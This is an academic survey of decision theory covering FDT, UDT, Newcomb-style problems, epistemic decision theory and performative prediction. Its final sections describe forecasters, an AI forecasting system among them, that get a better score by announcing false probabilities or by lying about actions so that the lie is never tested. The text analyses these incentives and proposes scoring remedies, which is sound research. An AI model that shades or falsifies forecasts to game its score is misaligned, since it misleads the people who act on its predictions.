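A reader of Nesov's post offered an everyday version. A lottery is selling its last two tickets for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. Other readers thought you should repay him, but pointed out that repaying a friend maintains a useful relationship, and that the neighbour would probably have handed over the winnings whether or not you were the sort of person who repays. The story is therefore better evidence for repaying friends than for paying Omega.

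### A full box and a rescued hitchhiker

In two related problems, an agent who follows the best policy usually ends up better off. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes the first from Gary Drescher, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box *when she sees that it is full*. The agent sees the million and must decide whether to take the $1,000 in the first box as well.

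The second is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. She is now in the city, next to a cash machine.

The table assumes that the predictor in the first problem is also right 99% of the time and that an agent who sees an empty box takes both boxes.

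| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Full box or rescue; she gives up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Full box or rescue; she keeps $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Empty box or no rescue | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Policy of giving up the $1,000 | $990,010 | −$10,990 |
| Policy of keeping it | $11,000 | −$990,000 |

Every figure in the first column is $1,001,000 higher than the figure beside it, so the two problems have the same structure. In both, the policy of giving up the $1,000 is worth $979,010 more in advance, but following it costs the agent $1,000 once she has seen the full box or reached the city. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a vivid pile of money distracts people when they choose boxes, and that a moral debt moves them to pay the driver. If the debt explains why they pay, the intuition about the driver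 doesn't support a theory of self-interested choice.

EDT recommends taking one box when the box is opaque and both when it is transparent, so an evidentialist would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing inside. She expects $990,000 with the blindfold and $11,000 without it, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* suggests that uncertainty about being in a simulation resolves the difficulty. The same idea applies to counterfactual mugging if Omega finds out what the agent would do on Tails by simulating her whenever the coin lands Heads. An agent who seems to see Tails could then be either the simulation or the real person. If she has credence ½ that she is the simulation and cares about the real person's money, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, the same $4,950. But Nesov stipulates that the coin really did land Tails and that paying changes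 nothing else, so an agent who is sure of this needs a different reason to pay.

### Three proposals

David Gauthier (1994), like Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen, held that an agent can have reason to carry out a plan she made earlier, even when a different act would now serve her better. This view covers a hitchhiker who sincerely promised to pay. It is harder to apply to counterfactual mugging, where the agent never had a chance to make a plan.

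Meacham removes the need for an actual plan. His theory tells the agent to do what she *would have* bound herself to do. Let a comprehensive strategy S be a rule that gives an act for every decision problem, where the problem includes the agent's credences, her utilities and the acts open to her at the time. Its value is

Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w), summed over the possible worlds w,

where ic and iu are her initial credences and utilities. The agent performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present problem. Meacham called the theory "committal" in 2009, and its later name is *cohesive* decision theory. The colon is a placeholder. In the evidential version, ic(w : S) is her credence in w conditional on following S, and in the causal version it is her credence that following S would bring w about. What she has learned still matters, since a strategy can give different acts for different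 credences, but it does not change how she ranks the strategies. In a second version, Meacham uses her current utilities, and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences may have been.

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* describes a later graphical form of it, in which the agent treats her policy as the output of the algorithm she runs. She works out the expected value of each possible policy, counting both the logical and the causal consequences of the algorithm's having that output, and then acts on the best policy. The theory is "updateless" because her observations don't change the credences she uses to compare policies. An observation only determines which part of the policy she carries out.

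FDT, the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, is easiest to state beside its rivals. Let V be the utility of the outcome, x what the agent has observed and a an act. Each theory recommends the act that maximises one of these expectations:

EDT: E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

CDT: E(V | Obs = x, do(Act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The operator *do* means that the agent imagines setting a variable from outside and recalculates only what depends on it. P stands for her credences and G for a graph of what depends on what, including on the results of computations. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure given these inputs. CDT sets the physical act, while FDT sets this output everywhere it has an influence, including inside the predictor. Unlike CDT, FDT does not condition on the observation x, so an agent who sees a full box does not raise the probability of a full box to 1 in her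 calculation. She considers what her procedure should return *for the input "full"*, and finds that returning "one box" makes it likely that the box is full. In counterfactual mugging, she likewise keeps the coin's probability at ½, and she pays.

FDT differs from conditioning on a policy, which keeps every correlation between the policy and the world. If people with the smoking lesion tend to have a policy of smoking, an evidentialist who chooses among policies will abstain. Under FDT she would smoke, because the lesion does not depend on the output of her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causalist would bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke.

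The other difference is that the formula sets the output for one input at a time. Suppose two copies of an agent see different numbers, 1 and 2, and each chooses A or B. They win $1 each if both choose A, $10 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. An agent who is sure that her procedure returns A for the other number does best to return A for hers, so always choosing A is a fixed point of this reasoning. An agent who compares whole policies chooses B for both numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version of FDT that compares policies, and that it makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents.

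FDT can also differ from EDT when a prediction affects only what the agent learns. In the "XOR blackmail" problem, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she will pay on receiving the letter. Once she has the letter, paying is proof that she has no termites, so she pays if she follows EDT. But her policy doesn't affect whether she has termites. If the probability of termites is 2%, a policy of paying costs $20,980 on average, while a policy of refusing costs $20,000. She refuses if she follows FDT or CDT.

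### When the agent can see the prediction

This comparison assumes that the agent follows the policy the predictor predicted. If she cannot see the prediction, any policy can satisfy this assumption. If she can see it, the prediction affects the very act it is supposed to match. Let g(m) be what she does if the predictor has predicted m. An accurate prediction is then a fixed point of g, m = g(m).

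Gibbard and Harper's version of the transparent boxes shows how this can fail. Their predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to take only that box, but they do not specify what she sees when she chooses. She has four deterministic policies.

| If she sees a full box | If she sees an empty box | Accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | "One box" |
| Takes both | Takes both | "Both boxes" |
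| Takes one | Takes both | Either |
| Takes both | Takes one | None |

The agent in the last row does the opposite of what the predictor expected. If the predictor expects her to take one box, she sees a million and takes both, and if it expects her to take both, she sees an empty box and takes only that one.

One response is to exclude her, as Meacham does by barring anyone whose dispositions make a correct prediction impossible. He adds that if both predictions would be correct, as in the third row, the predictor leaves the box empty. The best policy is then to take one box whether one sees that it is full or empty.

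Drescher's version avoids the difficulty by having the predictor consider only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, where every policy in the table specifies exactly one choice. The predictor expects the contrary agent to take both boxes, so it leaves the box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. This doesn't refute the prediction, which was about what she would do if she saw a full box. In this version, taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty does at least as well as any other policy.

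Letting the predictor randomise also restores a fixed point. Suppose it fills the box with a probability h equal to the probability that the agent takes one box. The contrary agent takes one box exactly when the box is empty, so h = 1 − h, and h is ½. The two probabilities match as required, but every time she still does the opposite of what the predictor expected. Another option is to drop the assumption that the predictor is accurate for every agent. It may then have an excellent record and still be wrong about her, but if she knows that she is contrary, she should not apply that record to herself.

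The same loop appears in a betting problem that Meacham takes from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An evidentialist always bets on the Red Sox, because if she hears that she will win, she prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. She loses an average of $0.70 a game. A causalist ignores the announcement and always bets on the Yankees, which is the best policy and gains an average of $0.70 a game. But if someone would bet on the Red Sox when told she will win and on the Yankees when told she will lose, either announcement would be false whenever the Yankees are going to win, so this problem too excludes such people.

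### Paying for nothing

The most common complaint about these theories is that following them means giving something up for nothing in return. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on future blackmailers. Under FDT she should refuse, because a blackmailer who foresaw a refusal would probably have left her alone. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

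Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mostly by arguing that agents who follow it end up with more. Schwarz answers that this depends on what one compares. Among people already facing the blackmailer or a full box, those who follow CDT do better. Those who follow FDT do better if one also counts how often each kind of agent gets into a good or bad situation, as in the dispute over the one-boxers' winnings. Even then, followers of FDT could do worse, because somebody might punish them and reward followers of CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that problem unfair, because the punishment depends on how agents decide and not on what they do or would do.

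Another of Schwarz's cases involves no such punishment. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. With invented utilities of 100 for a childless life, 60 for a miserable one and 0 for not existing, it does so if he puts the chance that he would not have existed above 40%. Schwarz objects that the man already exists, so having children can only make his life worse. A defender can reply that a family of causalists would have died out before he was born, but this again counts a benefit that his choice can no longer affect.

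Schwarz also thinks an engineer could get much of FDT's claimed benefits without changing the decision theory. A causalist who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will stay silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one who is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will deter blackmailers. But changing the agent's desires doesn't settle what a purely selfish agent should do.

Meacham considers a similar worry, that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way, and that if it means following his theory, an agent who follows it already does what is reasonable by her current credences. The case for the theory then has to rest on its verdicts in particular cases, not all of which favour it. Meacham counts one-boxing when the money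 is visible as a counterintuitive result. He also notes that, on his theory, an alcoholic who likes the company at a bar should go there even if she expects to start drinking, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober, and the theory gives no weight to the risk that she won't keep to it.

### What depends on the output of a function?

FDT needs a graph showing which events depend on the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators that are built differently but give the same answer to a sum. But two calculators can agree on every sum anyone has tried and differ on the next, and a predictor's rough model of an agent may match the agent's reasoning only in part. Neal's predictor, which sorts people by traits such as birthplace and education, does not seem to represent their reasoning at all, so FDT would presumably treat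 it like the lesion and recommend taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing the graph, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

A related difficulty is that a function has only one output for a given input. If FDT returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Barnett and Schwarz both point out that in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent could "prove" that the rejected act would have made her as rich as she likes. Schwarz adds that her credences under such a supposition may no longer obey the laws of probability. It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem may hold its answers to other problems fixed. If she may not, the theory might recommend an act because of the advantages of a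 different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. But a mathematician does not yet know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an agent who has worked out what FDT recommends already knows that it does not recommend anything else.

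Barnett avoids impossible suppositions by having the agent imagine that she is a different kind of person. In his *policy-based causal decision theory*, she chooses the act a that maximises

Σ Cr(o | do(Policy = πₐ)) · U(o), summed over the outcomes o,

where Cr is her credence and πₐ is the proposition that she is the kind of agent who does a in this problem. That may be false, but it is not contradictory, and Schwarz wonders why FDT does not use something similar. The policy influences both her act and the prediction by ordinary causes, so the theory recommends one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. The cost is a strong claim about what she controls. Barnett holds that by choosing to one-box she also chooses to *have been* a one-boxer when the predictor examined her. Joyce would say that she can only wish she had been.

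### Which earlier standpoint?

A theory that requires the agent to ignore what she has learned must specify how much to ignore. If h is the probability of Heads from the chosen standpoint, paying Omega is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive whenever h is above 1/101. The value of h is ½ on the morning of the toss and 0 after she sees Tails. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the ½ in Nesov's calculation comes from. It seems to come from having already decided to judge the policy from before the toss.

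Judging the policy from an even earlier standpoint raises new problems. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anybody who would have *refused* Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so she should refuse if p is above 0.33. By the time Omega appears, she knows which of them she has met, so No-mega counts only if she judges the policy from a standpoint before that discovery. Other commenters reply that No-mega is much less likely than Omega, given that she has met Omega. This makes paying the better policy, but it relies on something she has learned.

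Meacham lists several candidates for the initial credences: those the agent first had, those she ought to have with no evidence, and those of an ideal person in her situation. Barnett finds it hard to see why credences without any evidence should guide the agent. Following Preston Greene, he thinks the reasoning in Newcomb's problem requires an earlier position in time, not less evidence, so in his theory she keeps her current credences.

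Barnett also gives a counterexample to the principle, used by Yudkowsky and Soares, that agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. The best plan was to preregister and join, for a gain of $50. She cannot remember whether she preregistered, and her credence that she did is p. The expected value of joining is now 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars, so she should join only if p is at least ½, even though joining was part of the best plan. Barnett's theory gives this answer if a policy specifies only whether she joins. If a policy also specified whether she had preregistered, the theory would imply that she should join whatever the value of p. He argues that her uncertainty shows the earlier act is outside her control. This is reasonable, but a causalist can also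 say that the predictor's examination is outside the agent's control.

### A theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes that UDT and FDT do not really compete with CDT, because CDT concerns which act is rational now, while UDT and FDT concern what an agent would have done well to commit herself to. She can therefore make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do from then on whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. She does not need to foresee each problem, so the commitment could cover counterfactual mugging even if she never hears of the game before the toss.

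Schmied applies the idea to a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one will spray her home with glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left one is empty if a long-dead predictor expected her to take it on seeing a bomb there, and otherwise contains a bomb. The predictor errs once in 10²⁴ cases. She sees a bomb. Judged in advance, a policy of taking the left box avoids the cleaning at a 1 in 10²⁴ risk of burning to death, so it is better unless death is at least 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Under FDT, she should therefore take the left box, even though it will kill her. On Schmied's account, a committed agent who does this need not believe that she can change the past or that burning to death is now her best option. She is honouring a commitment made by her earlier self, much as people might keep a promise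 even when doing so harms them.

The proposal explains why a causalist might want to become someone who pays the driver. However, CDT gives an agent no reason to honour a commitment after the prediction has been made, or to extend one to predictions made before the commitment. Schmied thinks the problem with earlier predictions matters little for people, since hardly anyone has predicted them in enough detail. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a theory of rationality defective if it implies that agents should stop using it, while Joyce and Simon Burgess accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time.

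In the comments on Schmied's post, a reader he addresses as Wei, apparently Wei Dai, does not want to say that people should force their future selves to be irrational until he has ruled out a simpler account, on which they should always do what is rational. Schmied replies that rationality could have two parts, one for choice and one for commitment, though he says he does not ultimately accept the commitment account himself. Dividing rationality this way clarifies what the theories disagree about, but a rescued hitchhiker who never made the commitment still has to decide whether to pay.

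## Beliefs and forecasts that change what they are about

So far, predictors and copies have responded to what an agent does or would do. The world can also respond to what someone believes, as when the nervous speaker's worry made her more likely to stumble, or to what a forecaster announces. A belief that is correct given the world's response to it may then not be the belief that does best once its own effects are counted.

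*Epistemic decision theory* studies an agent who cares only about the accuracy of her credences. A common measure of inaccuracy is the *quadratic loss*, under which a credence of x in a proposition loses (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false, and the losses on different propositions add up. If the proposition has a chance q of being true whatever she believes, her expected loss is q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x², which is lowest only at x = q. A score with this property is *strictly proper*. Such a score normally gives her a reason to match her credence to the chance, but in 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described cases in which the chance depends on her credence.

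### Leap, Promotion and Imps

In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x, so every credence is self-consistent. His expected loss is x(1 − x), which is zero if he is certain of success or failure and reaches 0.25 if his credence is ½.

In *Promotion*, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and she cannot hide what she thinks. If her credence that he will promote her is x, the chance that he will is 1 − x. Only a credence of ½ is self-consistent, and it also has the lowest expected loss, 0.25.

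In *Imps*, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten comes out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x. Suppose she gives each of them exactly that credence. Her expected loss is then

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

If she believes what she sees, x is 1 and she loses 2.5, because she can only guess about the other children. If she can make herself certain that no child is there, she loses 1 on that belief and nothing on her ten beliefs about the others. The same calculation shows that the false belief gives a smaller total loss whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse.

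Greaves considered epistemic versions of several decision theories. The evidential and causal versions apply EDT and CDT to the act of adopting a belief, and the deliberational version also requires that act to be ratifiable. In these three cases the agent's credence causes the chance and she knows how, so all the versions recommend the same credences, which are 0 or 1 in Leap, ½ in Promotion, and, in Emily's case, 0 that the child she can see is there.

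The versions disagree when the belief doesn't influence the outcome. Suppose Alice's boss perfectly predicted today's credence last week and made his decision then, with the same chance, 1 − x, of promoting her. The evidential version still recommends ½. The causal version holds fixed her present credence q that he chose to promote her, so it recommends adopting q. It therefore recommends keeping a credence of 0.9, even though having that credence shows that her chance was only 0.1. The deliberational version accepts only ½. It rejects 0.9 because if Alice were sure she had that credence, she would prefer 0.1.

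None of these refinements helps with Imps. Emily has conclusive evidence that a child is in front of her, and denying it seems plainly irrational. But any reasonable measure of overall accuracy adds up the accuracy of separate beliefs in some way, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh one false belief. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe". She concludes that no theory that judges beliefs by how much accuracy they produce will match all our judgements about what it is rational to believe.

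### Judging the belief or the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, answer that Greaves has judged the wrong thing. In an example they borrow from Elizabeth Anscombe, a detective follows a man around a shop and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his shopping list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. An act is good if it changes the world as one wants, while a belief is good if it fits the world as it is.

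Let L(x, y) be the expected loss from holding credence y in a world that has responded to credence x. The best belief to *adopt* is the y that minimises L(y, y). But Konek and Levinstein hold that a belief x is rational to *have* only if no y makes L(x, y) smaller than L(x, x). The same two standards separate ex ante optimal policies from ratifiable ones. If the score is strictly proper, the beliefs that meet the second standard are exactly the self-consistent ones.

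| | Best credence to adopt | Credence it is rational to have |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Promotion | ½ | ½ |
| Imps (the visible child) | 0 | 1 |

Once Emily has taken the bribe, she knows that all eleven children are outdoors. Certainty that each of them is there would match the facts perfectly, while her own beliefs have a loss of 1. But if she switched to that certainty, each summerhouse child would have a 50% chance of staying indoors, and her expected loss would rise to 5. Konek and Levinstein think that increase bears only on what it is practical for her to do. Someone who wants accurate beliefs might also have a reason to build a particle collider or read her sister's diary, but she is not epistemically irrational if she does neither.

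Their standard sometimes leaves people with less accurate beliefs than they could have had. Konek and Levinstein compare this to choosing a present. Someone who bought their partner socks and slipped her a pill that makes her want socks would get a better match than by trying to find out what she likes, but nobody would call that person good at choosing presents.

The distinction deals well with Imps, but it needs an additional principle. The bribed Emily is certain of all her beliefs, so they are perfectly accurate when judged by her own credences. Konek and Levinstein therefore say that someone who knows the chances should use them, not her own credences, to estimate how inaccurate a belief is. They admit that this principle is not fully general, since a mind reader could also reward her for false beliefs about the chances themselves.

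If they are right, the demand for a fixed point is better justified for beliefs than for acts. A one-boxer can reasonably say that her choice need not be ratifiable, but it is much harder to argue that Emily should believe there is no child in front of her because of what the other children will do.

### When no credence is self-consistent

In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber argues for the requirement without relying on a measure of accuracy. Suppose a mind reader will detect your credence c in some proposition at a given moment and then set the proposition's chance to f(c), where f is a function you know. At that moment you know your credence, so you know that the chance will be f(c). By David Lewis's Principal Principle, your credence in a proposition should equal its chance if you know the chance. So c must equal f(c). Reaber thinks the argument also applies if a perfectly reliable predictor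 set the chance in advance, even though your credence then has no influence on it.

Some functions have no fixed point. Konek and Levinstein change Promotion so that Alice's boss will certainly promote her if her credence that he will is below ½, and certainly won't otherwise. Her credence ought then to be 1 if it is below ½ and 0 if it is ½ or more, so she can't have the credence she ought to have. Judged as an act, adopting a credence of ½ is still best, with a loss of 0.25, but she would then be half-confident of a promotion she knows she won't get.

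Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice is irrational whatever she believes, and they blame the world, whose "possible cruelty knows no bounds". Schwarz's objection to theories that require a ratifiable act also applies here, because their view gives Alice no help in choosing a credence.

Reaber finds it intuitively obvious that such dilemmas are impossible, but he rejects every argument he can find for this. One suggestion is that Alice may have an imprecise credence, such as the whole interval from 0 to 1, which must contain the chance. But people usually defend imprecise credences for cases where the chance is unknown, and Alice knows the chance in her case. Another suggestion is that she should get as close to a fixed point as she can. But if f(0) = ½ and f(x) = x/2 for every other x, the gap between credence and chance can be as small as one likes, and no credence minimizes it. Reaber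 also thinks that knowingly having a credence that differs from the chance is no more reasonable when the difference is small.

He has more hope of showing that the dilemmas cannot arise for people like us. Like Arntzenius in his reply about Death's sister, he appeals to continuity, arguing that a real mind reader cannot distinguish extremely close credences, so her response should vary continuously and have a fixed point.

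Continuity may not remove every difficulty. In Reaber's "Guessing Game", somebody will later ask you whether your credence in a proposition at a certain moment was more likely above ½ or not, and you plan to answer honestly. If you say it was not, she sets the chance of the proposition to about 0.9. If you say it was, or give no clear answer, she sets it to about 0.1. You cannot settle on a low credence, because you would foresee reporting it and making the chance high, and a high credence has the corresponding problem. You have to stay close to ½ and then swing to about 0.9 or 0.1 when you find out what you are going to say. Reaber worries that this may amount to a dilemma, because it is not clear why your credence would change in this way. But if you can't tell beforehand what you will answer, hearing yourself answer is new evidence, and changing your credence then is no stranger than changing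 it when you see how a coin has landed.

When there are several fixed points, Reaber thinks rationality probably has no informative rule for choosing among them. Maximising expected accuracy favours the ones farthest from ½, as in Leap, but he finds it implausible that rationality requires people to be opinionated. He imagines that the king of Mars has made a captive his adviser. Each morning the captive reads a prisoner's file, and the king has the prisoner executed with a chance equal to the captive's credence that the prisoner will be executed. After many days, the captive might come to think of himself as deciding each case. Fixed-point decision theory accepts the idea that forming such a belief can be a way of deciding, and uses utility to choose among self-consistent beliefs.

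### Correct forecasts in public

A forecaster who publishes a prediction has the same problem as Alice, since people may react to it. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether such a prediction can still be correct. Suppose a candidate would win 58% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe. If a pollster announces a share of x, she wins 0.66 − 0.2x. A forecast of 58% would be wrong, because she would win only 54.4%, but a forecast of 55% would be correct.

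In the same year, Herbert Simon used Brouwer's theorem to show that at least one correct forecast exists whenever the actual share varies continuously with the announced one. This holds whether voters rally to the leader or to the underdog. Simon also argued that reactions to forecasts will normally be continuous, because a slightly different forecast should change the result only slightly.

There may also be more than one correct forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system announces the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes

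f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. An honest newspaper can therefore determine whether the bank is probably safe or will probably fail by choosing among them.

### Why the most accurate forecast can be wrong

Even if a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may not want to make it. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced two terms for predictions that influence what they predict. A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would score better, given how the world responds to the original forecast. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the best expected score when its own influence is taken into account. In the notation used for Emily, a stable forecast p minimises L(p, y) over all y, while an optimal one minimises L(p, p). If the score is strictly proper, the stable forecasts are exactly the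 correct ones.

Suppose an event has probability 0.1 + 0.5p when the forecaster announces p. The only correct forecast is 0.2, and its expected quadratic loss is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. For any p, the expected loss is

(0.1 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.5p)p² = 0.1 + 0.3p.

This is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster scores best by announcing that the event is impossible, even though it then happens 10% of the time.

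If the actual probability is f, a forecaster who announces f still loses f(1 − f) on average, because she cannot know how the event will turn out. Announcing p instead adds (p − f)² to that average loss.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1275 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
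| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.0225 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.1600 | 0.40 |

Moving from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.0025 to the forecaster's expected penalty through error but removes 0.0325 by making the event rarer and so easier to predict. Near a correct forecast, the increase from a small misstatement depends on its square, while the reduction is roughly proportional to the misstatement itself. The forecaster can therefore almost always lower the expected penalty by shading the forecast. The promotion case is an exception because its fixed point is ½, where the event is hardest to predict and a small change in its chance hardly affects how predictable it is.

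A forecaster who only corrects past errors behaves differently. If she announces 0%, the event happens 10% of the time. She then announces 10%, and it happens 15% of the time. Each time she takes the last observed frequency as given and announces it, so her forecasts approach the stable forecast of 20%.

In the bank example, the choice of method could matter a lot. A newspaper that keeps correcting its forecast moves to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above. Each of these forecasts has an expected loss of 0.09. But forecasting that a run is certain has the lowest expected loss, 0.054, and makes the probability of a run 94.6%.

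### Can a better scoring rule make the forecaster honest?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that replacing the quadratic loss with another strictly proper score does not avoid the problem in every case. For each such score, there is a world with a single correct forecast in which some other forecast scores better. If the world's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an optimal forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never correct. They study this partly because some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only make forecasts, and a proper score is an obvious choice for training them.

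They also limit how wrong the optimal forecast can be. Suppose there are two outcomes, the score is quadratic, and changing the forecast by some amount changes the actual probability by at most α times that amount. If p is the optimal forecast, then

|p − f(p)| ≤ α|p − ½| ≤ α/2.

If α is below 1, there is only one correct forecast, and p is within α/(1 − α) × |p − ½| of it. With α = 0.5, the error can be as large as 0.25. For example, if the actual probability is 0.24 + 0.5p, the correct forecast is 48%, but the best-scoring forecast is again 0%, and the event then happens 24% of the time. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly chosen worlds, the straight-line distance between the announced and actual probabilities averaged 0.10.

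With two outcomes and a known limit on α, a suitable score can make the error arbitrarily small. The penalty for errors must exceed what the forecaster could gain by making the event more predictable. In the exponential rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the penalty grows steeply with the probability. With α = 0.5 and a permitted error of 0.01 by the same measure of distance, the penalty for a small mistake is about 360 times as large near a probability of ⅔ as near ½. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has stakes this uneven, which makes it hard to use. A human expert might get thousands of dollars for care at one probability and almost nothing at another, and an AI system trained this way might forecast badly where the stakes are low.

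With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster has little influence, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore suggest changing the objective. Under suitable conditions, a training method that improves the forecast while holding the world's response fixed leads to a stable forecast, and a prediction market in which each trader has little weight leads to one that is at least approximately stable. The forecaster then has no incentive to choose one correct forecast over another, although the starting point may determine which one it reaches, as with the bank.

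### Forecasting what follows from each response

Forecasts often change events only because somebody acts on them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of an epidemic. If a forecaster gives a probability above ½ of many infections, the government imposes social distancing and there are few infections. If she gives ½ or less, the government does nothing and there are many. No probability she gives is correct. But she can correctly forecast many infections without distancing and few with it, because her forecast affects infections only by changing whether the government acts.

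Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which variables may influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition accounts for every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome.

Even so, the forecaster may prefer to lie about an action if the lie ensures that nobody takes it. In an example that they adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a decision maker wants some event to happen and takes whichever of two actions the forecaster says makes it more likely. The event's probability is 0.5 under the first action and 0.25 under the second. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action, and her expected quadratic loss is 0.25. If she says that the first action gives a probability of only 0.2 and tells the truth about the second, he takes the second. Her false forecast is then never tested, and her expected loss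 is only 0.1875.

To minimize her loss, the forecaster may also have to be wrong about the action people take. Suppose one action makes the event a coin toss and another makes it impossible, but people take the second only if she gets the event's probability under that action wrong. If she says this probability is 0.01, people take the second action and her loss is 0.0001. A fully correct forecast would lead them to take the first action, and her loss would be 0.25. Boeken and colleagues use this kind of response to prove that, without restrictions on how people choose among actions, ordinary scoring rules cannot generally ensure correct forecasts, even for the actions people take.

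They propose two remedies. One, for forecasts that a decision maker uses, ties the forecaster's reward to the decision maker's utility and adds a suitably scaled proper score to keep the forecast accurate. In the example of the two actions, suppose the forecaster's reward is 1 if the event happens, minus k times her quadratic loss. She gets 0.5 − 0.25k on average if she is honest and 0.25 − 0.1875k if she lies, so honesty gives her more as long as k is below 4.

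The other remedy is to score only the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. In the earlier table, 0.2 is then the best forecast, because the score penalizes the forecaster's error but not the event's unpredictability. Since nobody observes the actual probability f, the score has to use an estimate that is right on average. If the same forecast p leads to two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, each counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, then (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages (p − f)². A single yes-or-no outcome is not enough. For a given p, the average of any score based on one outcome is a straight line in f, and no straight line is zero at f = p and positive on both sides. This remedy is therefore more practical for daily traffic forecasts than for an election, which happens only once.

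## Fixed-point decision theory: choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

Reaber doubted that rationality has any informative rule for choosing among several self-consistent beliefs. *Fixed-point decision theory* (FixDT) proposes one, which is to adopt the self-consistent belief with the highest expected utility.

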